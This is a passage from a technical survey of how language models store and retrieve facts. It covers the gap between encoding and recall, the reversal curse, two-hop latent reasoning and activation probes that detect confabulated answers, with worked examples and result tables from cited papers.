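Without reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts, according to the paper's results and an August 2026 summary by Calderon and colleagues. (The range of 25 to 33 percent given earlier comes from the paper's introduction.) With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent. Larger Gemma 3 models had far fewer missing facts, but recall failures made up a larger share of their remaining errors.

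Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. Suppose a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question about a fact. It would then encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of facts but know only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent, even with equally hard questions. Real questions about a fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller. Models also do worse on the two questions that ask for the subject. But even on questions that asked for the attribute, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap.

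Popularity affects recall much more than it affects encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |

The strongest current models seem to struggle with obscure subjects mostly because they fail to recall facts they have stored. Gemma 3 4B still stored a much smaller share of the facts about obscure subjects than about popular ones. Researchers had usually taken poor results on obscure subjects, like GPT-3's on PopQA, as a sign that models had never stored the facts.

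The results may also mean that models store facts with varying strength. Training that mentions a fact only a few times might leave an association too weak to produce the answer after a bare question but strong enough to produce it after 100 words of context. The tests would classify such a fact as encoded but not known, though more training on it could still help.

When models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly. Reasoning helped most with the facts that were hardest to recall. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for the least popular facts and 11.3 points for the most popular.

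Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. They reject the explanation that reasoning makes answers more varied, so that some are right by luck, because the models' answers to a question became more consistently correct. A model could also work out the answer from other facts, but the questions don't require several steps, and reasoning helped much less when the model had not encoded the fact. Their conclusion is plausible, although a model that lacks one fact about a subject may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer, which could also explain the last result.

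The surrounding text can also make recall fail. Simhi and colleagues took questions that language models had answered correctly every time and put three other questions with wrong answers before them, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H. The models then got 11 to 24 percent of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong. Even among questions that two models had both known, the models mostly failed on different ones, so the failures can't all come from a shared set of difficult facts.

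A model's activations partly reveal which kind of error it has made. Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish correct answers, errors the model made despite knowing the answer, and errors it made because it didn't know the answer. The classifier was right 60 to 70 percent of the time when the prompt contained false answers, but only about 50 percent of the time with the milder prompts. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

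### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

A model can sometimes recognise an answer that it almost never produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by comparing a model's scores for right and wrong answers. For a single question,

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

A K of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. K depends on how researchers obtain the scores. External scores use the probabilities a model assigns to its output, such as the probability of generating an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores can use any activation, and Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe on the model's hidden state. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal scores give a higher average K than any external scores.

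One example is asking Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
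| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model usually outputs "BMW", but the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but 14 percent for Llama 3 8B, largely because Llama was good at judging answers when asked directly.

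The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and all 1,000 were wrong for 56 percent of the questions. They then added the right answer to the list. For 9 percent of all questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples. This is a problem for any test that infers ignorance from repeated failure, including Simhi and colleagues' test with six attempts.

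But a probe can rank an answer first without rating it likely to be correct, which makes the ranking weaker evidence. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5 percent chance of being correct and "Volvo" only 8 percent, and K was still 1 because the wrong answers scored even lower. A probe might also learn what right answers to a type of question tend to look like. Gekhman and colleagues guard against this by comparing many plausible answers to the same question, including wrong answers the model produced, but they used only one wording of each question.

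Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, the same method would have reached 32.0 percent. Most of the possible improvement was lost because the models never generated the right answers that the probe would have picked.

### When another token wins at the output

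Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examine the last step, at which the model chooses the first token of its answer. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights on 500 PopQA questions each. The selection margin is the difference between two logits, where h is the final state and W is a token's vector in the unembedding matrix:

M = h · W_answer − h · W_alternative

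The alternative is the highest-scoring wrong token. If the margin is negative, the model starts its answer with that token. These errors all have a negative margin, whether the model lacks the fact, fails to retrieve it or retrieves it too weakly, so we can't identify the cause from the margin alone.

To find out whether there was evidence for the right token earlier in the computation, Ruscio and Thompson used three readers on the middle layers:

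- the logit lens
- a translator trained to convert each layer's state into the final one, which corrects some of the logit lens's errors
- a probe trained to distinguish right tokens from other answers to the same relation

A failure counts as readable if the right token's best score is higher than every decoy's best score. The decoys are up to eight answers to other questions about the same relation.

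| Reader | Readable share of failures, across models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Trained translator | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| All three agree | 10–16% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

With eight decoys, picking at random would succeed about 11 percent of the time, close to the result for random labels. The trained probe does clearly better, so some failures contain evidence for the right answer. But the readers often differ on which failures contain it, and each finds none in more than half of the failures.

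Ruscio and Thompson then increased the right token's support, meaning how far the final state points in that token's direction. For each failure, they raised it to the median among questions the model had answered correctly. The edit also changes the alternative token's logit if the two tokens' directions overlap.

An invented example shows why this can fail. Let the vector for "Hamburg" be (1, 0) and the vector for "Berlin" be (0.6, 0.8). The edit sets the first coordinate of the final state to 4.

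| Final state | Hamburg before | Berlin before | Hamburg after | Berlin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| (1, 3) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The edit corrects the first failure but not the second, because "Berlin" starts with a larger lead and gains from the edit too. In the real models, the edit made the right token win in 83 to 92 percent of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in less than 1 percent. Lowering the alternative's support to a typical level worked in only 3 to 8 percent, which suggests that the usual problem is weak support for the right token rather than an unusually strong alternative.

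The edit's success doesn't show that the models had stored the answers, because the researchers used the right answer to choose the edit's direction. The edit also worked on failures in which the readers found no evidence for that answer. When the researchers paired failures with similar margins, the edit was 7 to 16 percentage points less likely to correct those in which the logit lens could read the answer.

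In the newer Qwen3 family, the edit worked less often in smaller models. It corrected 47 percent of failures in the model with 0.6 billion weights and 85 percent in the one with 14 billion. An earlier version of the paper divided models into those limited by weak answers and those limited by strong alternatives. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew this claim after finding their code had normalised the final state twice.

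Common tokens have an advantage at the output. In 67 to 82 percent of failures, the model's average final state favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this bias was related to how often tokens appear in text. But removing the direction linked to token frequency corrected only 2 to 5 percent of failures.

The wording of the prompt can determine whether the right token gets enough support. For 18 to 45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that didn't. They copied the residual stream from the successful run into the failing one, three-quarters of the way through the layers. The right token then ranked first in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 percent when the copy came from a different question. In the successful runs, support for the answer had therefore built up before the last quarter of the network,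 so at least some errors begin as weaker retrieval in earlier layers.

### Why the right first token is often not enough

When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit while the models were generating text, the first token was right in 83 to 93 percent of the earlier failures, but the full answer was right in only 30 to 38 percent. The edit affects only one step, and the model has to produce the rest of the answer without it. Different names can also begin with the same token, so the model may go on to name someone else.

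Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, got similar results without changing any activations. They wrote the first token of the right answer into the response and let the model continue. In 16 open models with up to 72 billion weights, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Larger models made fewer errors, but the method did not correct a smaller share of them. The share was 40 to 50 percent in all but the three weakest models.

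A first token reveals part of the answer, and sometimes a whole word, so Sok and colleagues tested whether the models were using more than this clue. Most of the errors that the token corrected were on questions that the same model could also answer by reasoning. The models were also more confident when they continued from right first tokens than from wrong ones that suited the same kind of answer and had been about equally probable. These results are good evidence that many of the corrected errors were failures to recall a stored fact, though some may have been guesses that the token made easier.

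The token helped most when the model had already ranked it highly. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when it had ranked second to fifth, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. Finding the right start without knowing the answer is much harder. When Sok and colleagues had models try different first characters, accuracy barely improved, because the models still ranked their own wrong starts higher.

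## Why reversed and chained questions fail

A model that reliably recalls an attribute when given the subject may fail when given the attribute and asked for the subject. It may also fail to combine two facts it can recall separately. Both failures happen largely because the model looks up facts from the subject's vector and goes through its layers only once for each token it writes.

### The reversal curse

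GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but did not name Cruise when asked for Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name them 79 percent of the time. When asked for the child of a parent it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Llama models without chat training showed the same asymmetry, so the gap probably isn't explained just by GPT-4's training, which may have led it to avoid discussing private individuals.

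Nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training data gave the parts of each of these facts, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on invented facts. Some put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly after fine-tuning.

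| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After models were trained on facts that put the name first, prompting them with the description made the right name no more probable than a random one. Larger models did no better, and adding other facts in both orders to the training data didn't help. The models could still reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so they can handle the logic of the question, and the problem lies in what training stores.

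### Why the lookup runs one way

The associative memory described earlier shows how this can happen. Let the vector for Cruise be (1, 0) and the vector for Pfeiffer be (0, 1). Storing Pfeiffer as the value for the key Cruise gives a matrix W with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0).

- W · Cruise = (0, 1), which is Pfeiffer.
- W · Pfeiffer = (0, 0), which is nothing.

The reversed fact needs a 1 in the top right corner of W. In principle W already contains the information, because its transpose turns Pfeiffer into Cruise, but a transformer doesn't multiply by the transpose when it answers a question. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training only on forward facts leaves that corner at zero. The right answer then scores no higher than the wrong ones, as in the GPT-3 experiment.

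Reversed questions can fail because a language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" teaches it to predict Pfeiffer's name from Cruise's. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this does not directly reinforce the separate task of predicting Cruise's name from Pfeiffer's.

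The remedies that work train the model in the reverse direction too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and text with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved reversed recall. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions.

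But such training may not make a stored fact reversible. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a model can recall a fact in reverse only if it had to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for during training. Their probes suggest that the model then stores a separate entry for each direction. This would also explain why ROME has to edit each direction separately.

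### Recognising an answer the model can't produce

Current models answer most reversed questions correctly, but they still do worse on them than on forward questions. Calderon and colleagues compared both directions on facts that each model had encoded, without letting the models reason first. The researchers asked each question in both open-ended and multiple-choice form.

| | Attribute, open question | Subject, open question | Attribute, multiple choice | Subject, multiple choice |
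|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | 83.0% | 96.2% | 96.0% |

These gaps are far smaller than GPT-3's, but newer models may not have learned to reverse facts. Many well-known facts appear on the web in both orders, so a model can learn each direction separately. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare.

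In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and for nine they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse. Their test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that multiple choice puts the subject's name in the prompt, so the model can use its ordinary forward lookup. For example, when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with "Oasis" among the options, the model can look up where Oasis first played and compare that with the Boardwalk.

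Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting a model write down candidates and check each one. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 percentage points to 2.

### Two lookups in one pass

To complete "The mother tongue of the spouse of Joachim Sauer is", a model has to identify Sauer's wife, Angela Merkel, and then recall her mother tongue. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Merkel the bridge entity. Such questions are hard to test fairly because a model could guess the answer without identifying the bridge entity, as it could here by inferring "German" from Sauer's name.

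Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for signs of each step in Llama 2. They tested for the first step by changing the bridge entity that a prompt described, for example by replacing "the mother of the singer of 'Thriller'" with "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", which refers to Stevie Wonder. At the best layer, this raised the logit-lens score for the new bridge entity in 71 percent of cases in the smallest model and 78 percent in the largest, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

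The test for the second step was to push the vector towards "Stevie Wonder" and check whether the model's predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in 64 percent of cases in the smallest model and 61 percent in the largest, so size improved only the first step. Results varied widely between types of question. Both tests count any change in the right direction, however small, so they are better evidence that the two steps are connected than that the steps determine the answer.

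Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced the order of the steps in six models. They removed questions that a model could still answer without the subject or without the first relation. To read a vector, they inserted it into an unrelated prompt and let the model describe it in words, a method called Patchscopes. Their averages for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, suggest how it would answer the question about Sauer:

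1. By about layer 9, the vector at "Sauer" identifies Angela Merkel. It can take "spouse" into account because that word comes before his name.
2. Around layer 10, attention carries information about her to "is".
3. By about layer 14, the vector at "is" identifies German as the answer.
4. Around layers 27 and 28, attention and MLP outputs start to rank "German" first as the next token.

The third step is the difficult one. Hochman and colleagues found that when a prompt names Merkel, a similar Llama model typically needs only about five layers to look up her attributes. Here the model doesn't identify her until layer 9, after those layers have run. Later layers can supply "German" only if they store that fact too.

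When Llama 3 8B knew both facts but answered the two-hop question wrongly, the timing was different.

| Average layer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at the subject | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information moves to the answer position | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Right answer readable at the answer position | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In the failures, information left the subject, on average, before the bridge entity was readable there. These averages cover only the cases in which the researchers detected each step, and the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in only four of the six models.

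Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer and reran the rest of the model. In the example, the vector that already identifies Merkel would then pass through the layers that store her mother tongue. Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

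That range is an upper limit. A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. Some could succeed by chance, and nobody yet knows how to choose the right pair in advance. The result shows that the model often has the parts it needs, but it doesn't show that lateness caused every corrected failure.

### When the bridge entity becomes the answer

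A model may also answer with the bridge entity. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The right answer is Leopold, and the bridge entity is Maria. Across 568 such prompts, the model favoured the right answer in 52 percent and the bridge entity in 42 percent. In the rest, it skipped the first relation and favoured the spouse of the person named, who in the Mozart example is Constanze.

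The wording helps explain this failure. The vector at "mother" can't depend on the words that follow, so it is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", and in the upper layers it promotes "Maria". When attention copies that vector to the answer position at about layer 28, only a few layers remain to change the answer from "Maria" to "Leopold". Those layers raise the logit of "Leopold", but they raise the logit of "Maria" more.

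Yu and colleagues therefore added a component that, after a first pass, lets layer 6 attend to the upper layers' vectors before the model runs again. After they trained this component, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent. The baseline was the unmodified model, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. But in a separate arithmetic test, the component worked best at layer 6 and steadily less well in higher layers, as we would expect if the information has to return early enough.

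Longer chains don't always follow this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. For four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the end of the prompt by layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity was not readable at the subject until layer 5.6. They found no such inversion in two-step questions.

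The later words of a long question may cause a model to represent the answer before it has worked through the chain of facts. For example, a question that ends by asking for a capital could make a few famous capitals detectable in the model's internal state. This can favour the right answer without connecting the facts, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model took each step.

### Facts learned separately

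Layer order can't be the whole explanation. If each fact were in a random layer, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so a model should answer about half of all two-hop questions. Balesni, Korbak and Evans make this argument in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) and report much worse results with invented facts. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", in separate documents. The training also included two-hop questions about other characters.

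The models learned the individual facts but did no better than chance when they had to immediately name the birthplace of Russ's spouse. The researchers then put the facts in the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed near zero. A final round of training changed all the layers and might have disturbed this arrangement, so the result is only moderate evidence against the layer-order account.

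Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents the bridge entity differently as an output and as an input. In the associative memory, the first lookup returns Merkel's value, the vector that makes the model write her name. The second lookup needs her key:

- first lookup: W · k(Sauer) = v(Merkel)
- second lookup: W · k(Merkel) = v(German)

Unless something converts v(Merkel) into k(Merkel), the second lookup returns little or nothing, just as W · Pfeiffer did. On this account, reversed and chained questions both fail because they require the model to use a stored value as a key.

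The models could sometimes combine facts under easier conditions. Accuracy rose above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document, perhaps because the model then learned a direct link from Russ to Showing. Llama 3 8B also answered about 20 percent of two-hop questions correctly when it had learned only the first fact through fine-tuning and the second was a real one, such as who created the programming language Scala. It could recall about 65 percent of the real facts. The researchers can't explain why one real fact helps so much.

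*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models could answer new two-hop questions when the second step stayed within the training distribution, but failed when it didn't, even if they knew both facts. The paper proposes a looped architecture, which aligns the representations in different layers and would let the second lookup work like the first.

### Why writing out the steps helps

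If a model first writes "The spouse of Joachim Sauer is Angela Merkel", her name becomes part of the text, and its tokens pass through every layer, starting from the first. The early layers can then look up her attributes as they would for any name in a prompt. Writing the name also turns an output into an input, so the model no longer has to convert one representation into another. Balesni and colleagues' models performed at chance when they answered immediately but did well on the same questions when they wrote out the steps.

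Newer models depend less on this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5 percent of the time.

| | Two steps | Three steps |
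|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning could have gone undetected. The tests cover models released by the end of 2025, and later ones may do better. The gains can't be attributed to size alone, because the newer models differ from GPT-4 in many other ways.

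Filler text after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300, raised the scores for Claude and Gemini. Without it, Gemini scored 46 percent on two-step questions and 18 percent on three-step questions. The numbers are the same for every question, so they can't carry an intermediate answer back to the first layer as a written name does. They only give the model more token positions to work on in parallel. Both the number of layers and the number of positions therefore limit chained recall.

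## Detecting confabulation from activations

A model's activations may differ between right and wrong answers even though the answers look alike, and researchers have trained probes to detect the difference. These probes take very little compute to run and usually separate invented details from correct ones better than the model's own probabilities do. When errors are rare, however, many of the details they flag are correct.

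### Building a detector

Suppose we want to know when a model is inventing its answer to a trivia question. We can build a detector in six steps:

1. Collect answers. The model answers a few thousand questions in its own words.
2. Label each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. Choose a layer and a token, and save the vector h that the model computes there for each answer.
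4. Fit a probe, p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for wrong answers and low for right ones.
5. Set a threshold for p, above which the detector flags an answer.
6. Test the detector on new questions, ideally of a different kind.

For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An answer with h = (1.5, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is 0.82. An answer with h = (0.5, 1) gives −1, so p is 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the first. Lowering the threshold flags more wrong answers but also more right ones. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but using the detector requires picking one.

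The H-Neurons classifier works the same way, except that its inputs are the contributions of single neurons.

### The token that carries the answer

An early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), probed activations at the last token of statements the model had not written. Later studies often used the last token of the model's answer or of the prompt. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that when models answer in full sentences, probes detect errors better at the tokens that contain the exact answer.

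A model asked for the capital of Connecticut might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and go on describing the city. The activation vector at the end of the reply may contain little information about whether "Hartford" was right. The vector at the last token of the prompt is the same whichever answer the model then samples, so it can't be used to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues therefore probed the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that would change the answer's correctness if altered. They used a language model to find these tokens.

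The table gives AUROCs for the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The last row uses only the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, without a probe.

| Where the detector looks | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, maths | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
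| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The exact answer token gave the best detection every time, although for Llama on TriviaQA the gain was only 0.02. The signal was already strong just after the prompt, weakened as the model began its sentence, and peaked at the answer. Middle to late layers usually worked best.

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) proposes training the detector and the choice of tokens together to avoid the extra step of finding the answer first.

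### Estimating knowledge before the answer

A probe can also run before the model writes anything. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) read the vector at the last token of a subject's name, where enrichment gathers the subject's attributes. They gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, and averaged the vectors from three layers about three-quarters of the way up the model. From this average, the probe predicted what share of questions about the subject the model would answer correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, answered 67 percent of 12 questions about George Washington correctly.

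Across six models with up to 13 billion weights, the predicted and actual shares had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68. The correlation was only 0.25 to 0.32 when Wikipedia page views were used instead. That baseline is probably too weak, since a few famous subjects get far more views than the rest. Gottesman and Geva also tried the logarithm of page views, which nearly matched the probe in one test, at predicting the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B (0.65 against the probe's 0.66).

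However, popularity can't explain everything the probe measures. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects raised those subjects' scores, while the scores of other subjects tended to fall. The fine-tuning changed what the model stored without changing how popular the subjects were.

The probe gives each subject a single score, so it can't predict which question about Washington the model will get wrong. It is better suited to deciding whether the model should search before it answers.

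### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, needs neither labelled answers nor access to activations. The model answers the same question several times, and another model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Suppose a model is asked ten times where Angela Merkel was born, and answers Hamburg six times, Berlin three times and Leipzig once. Using natural logarithms, the entropy of these answers is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same city and 2.30 if they named ten different ones. "Hamburg" and "She was born in Hamburg" count as the same answer, so differences in wording don't raise the score. But a model that says "Berlin" all ten times also scores 0, the same as a model that always gives the correct answer, Hamburg.

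Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states. The training targets come from the model's own repeated answers, so nobody has to label which answers are correct. Once trained, the probe needs no sampling, but it is somewhat less accurate than sampling, as Obeso, Arditi and colleagues note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025).

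### Whether a detector works on other tasks

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, partly because the scoring counted an AUROC of 0.4, for example, as 0.6 in case the signal had reversed between tasks. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for a single signal of truth that works on every task.

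The transferred probes rarely did better than the lowest-logit method, which needs no training. They transferred well mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense puzzles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill. A detector trained on trivia may therefore be no better at catching errors in sentiment analysis than the model's own probabilities.

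### Invented details in long answers

A chatbot's reply may contain dozens of claims, and a single score for the whole reply doesn't show which ones are invented. Obeso and colleagues built a detector that scores every token as the model writes. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because these have clear boundaries, which makes it possible to label their exact tokens.

Researchers asked models for long, detailed answers about topics such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in the answers, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels counted as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84 percent of the labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling caught 81 percent of them but also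 rejected 16 percent of the unaltered entities. Labelling errors like these affect both a probe's training and its test scores.

The linear probe reads a layer 95 percent of the way up the model. Often only part of an entity reveals the mistake, so the score of an entity is the highest score among its tokens:

score of entity = max(p₁, p₂, …)

If the four tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80, the phrase's score is the maximum, 0.80. Training starts by fitting each token separately and gradually shifts to fitting the phrase's maximum, so the probe can rely on the most informative token.

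A second version adds LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices inserted into the model's layers, to make the activations easier to classify. The adapters also change what the model writes. Without a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell from 71 to 63 percent. Adding the penalty prevented this drop and lowered the AUROC by only 0.004.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench contains medical questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems. Neither was part of the training data.

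| | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes outperform the other methods most on long answers. Computing semantic entropy there meant cutting the text off just before each entity and sampling ten continuations. Many different continuations can be true at such a point, so the entropy is probably a poor guide to confabulation. On short questions, the probes' advantage is less consistent. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on TriviaQA, the plain entropy of the next-token prediction scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92.

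Asking the models directly worked much less well for long answers. When the researchers quoted a sentence from a model's reply and asked the model whether the sentence contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question barely helped.

The probes also worked on text written by other models. A LoRA probe's performance usually dropped by only 0.02 to 0.04, although its own model had to process the text too. Probes trained on long answers did nearly as well on short trivia answers as probes trained on trivia, but those trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

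The MATH result seems to conflict with Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes transfer poorly between skills. Obeso and colleagues used far more varied training text, which may explain the difference. The conflict is also smaller than it looks in the table. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the linear probe scored 0.845 on MATH and semantic entropy scored 0.852, so the transferred probe again had no advantage over a method that needs no training.

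The method doesn't fit well with errors in which each detail is real or plausible but the claim connecting them is false. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", for example, the academy is real and the year may be plausible, but the person may never have been elected. The labelling sometimes dealt with this by marking the whole phrase.

More complex probes may improve detection slightly. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and report that the AUROC for Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on long answers. They list the same figures for accuracy, so one of the two columns may be wrong. The share of hallucinations caught at a 10 percent false positive rate rose only from 69 to 70 percent.

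### How many flags are right

The earlier false-alarm example, with 50 wrong answers in 1,000, is one case of a general formula. Let b be the share of claims that are invented, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flags that are right = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the LoRA probe detected 72 percent of hallucinated entities at a false positive rate of 10 percent. If 5 percent of claims were invented, the probe would flag 36 invented claims and 95 true ones in every 1,000, so only 27 percent of the claims it flagged would be invented.

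| Share of claims invented | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 40% | 83% |

If 5 percent of claims are invented, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1 percent for 80 percent of flags to be right. The detector would also have to keep catching the same share of invented claims.

Acting on the flags has a price even when wrong answers are common. Obeso and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B say "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed 0.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Their percentages translate into these numbers per 1,000 questions:

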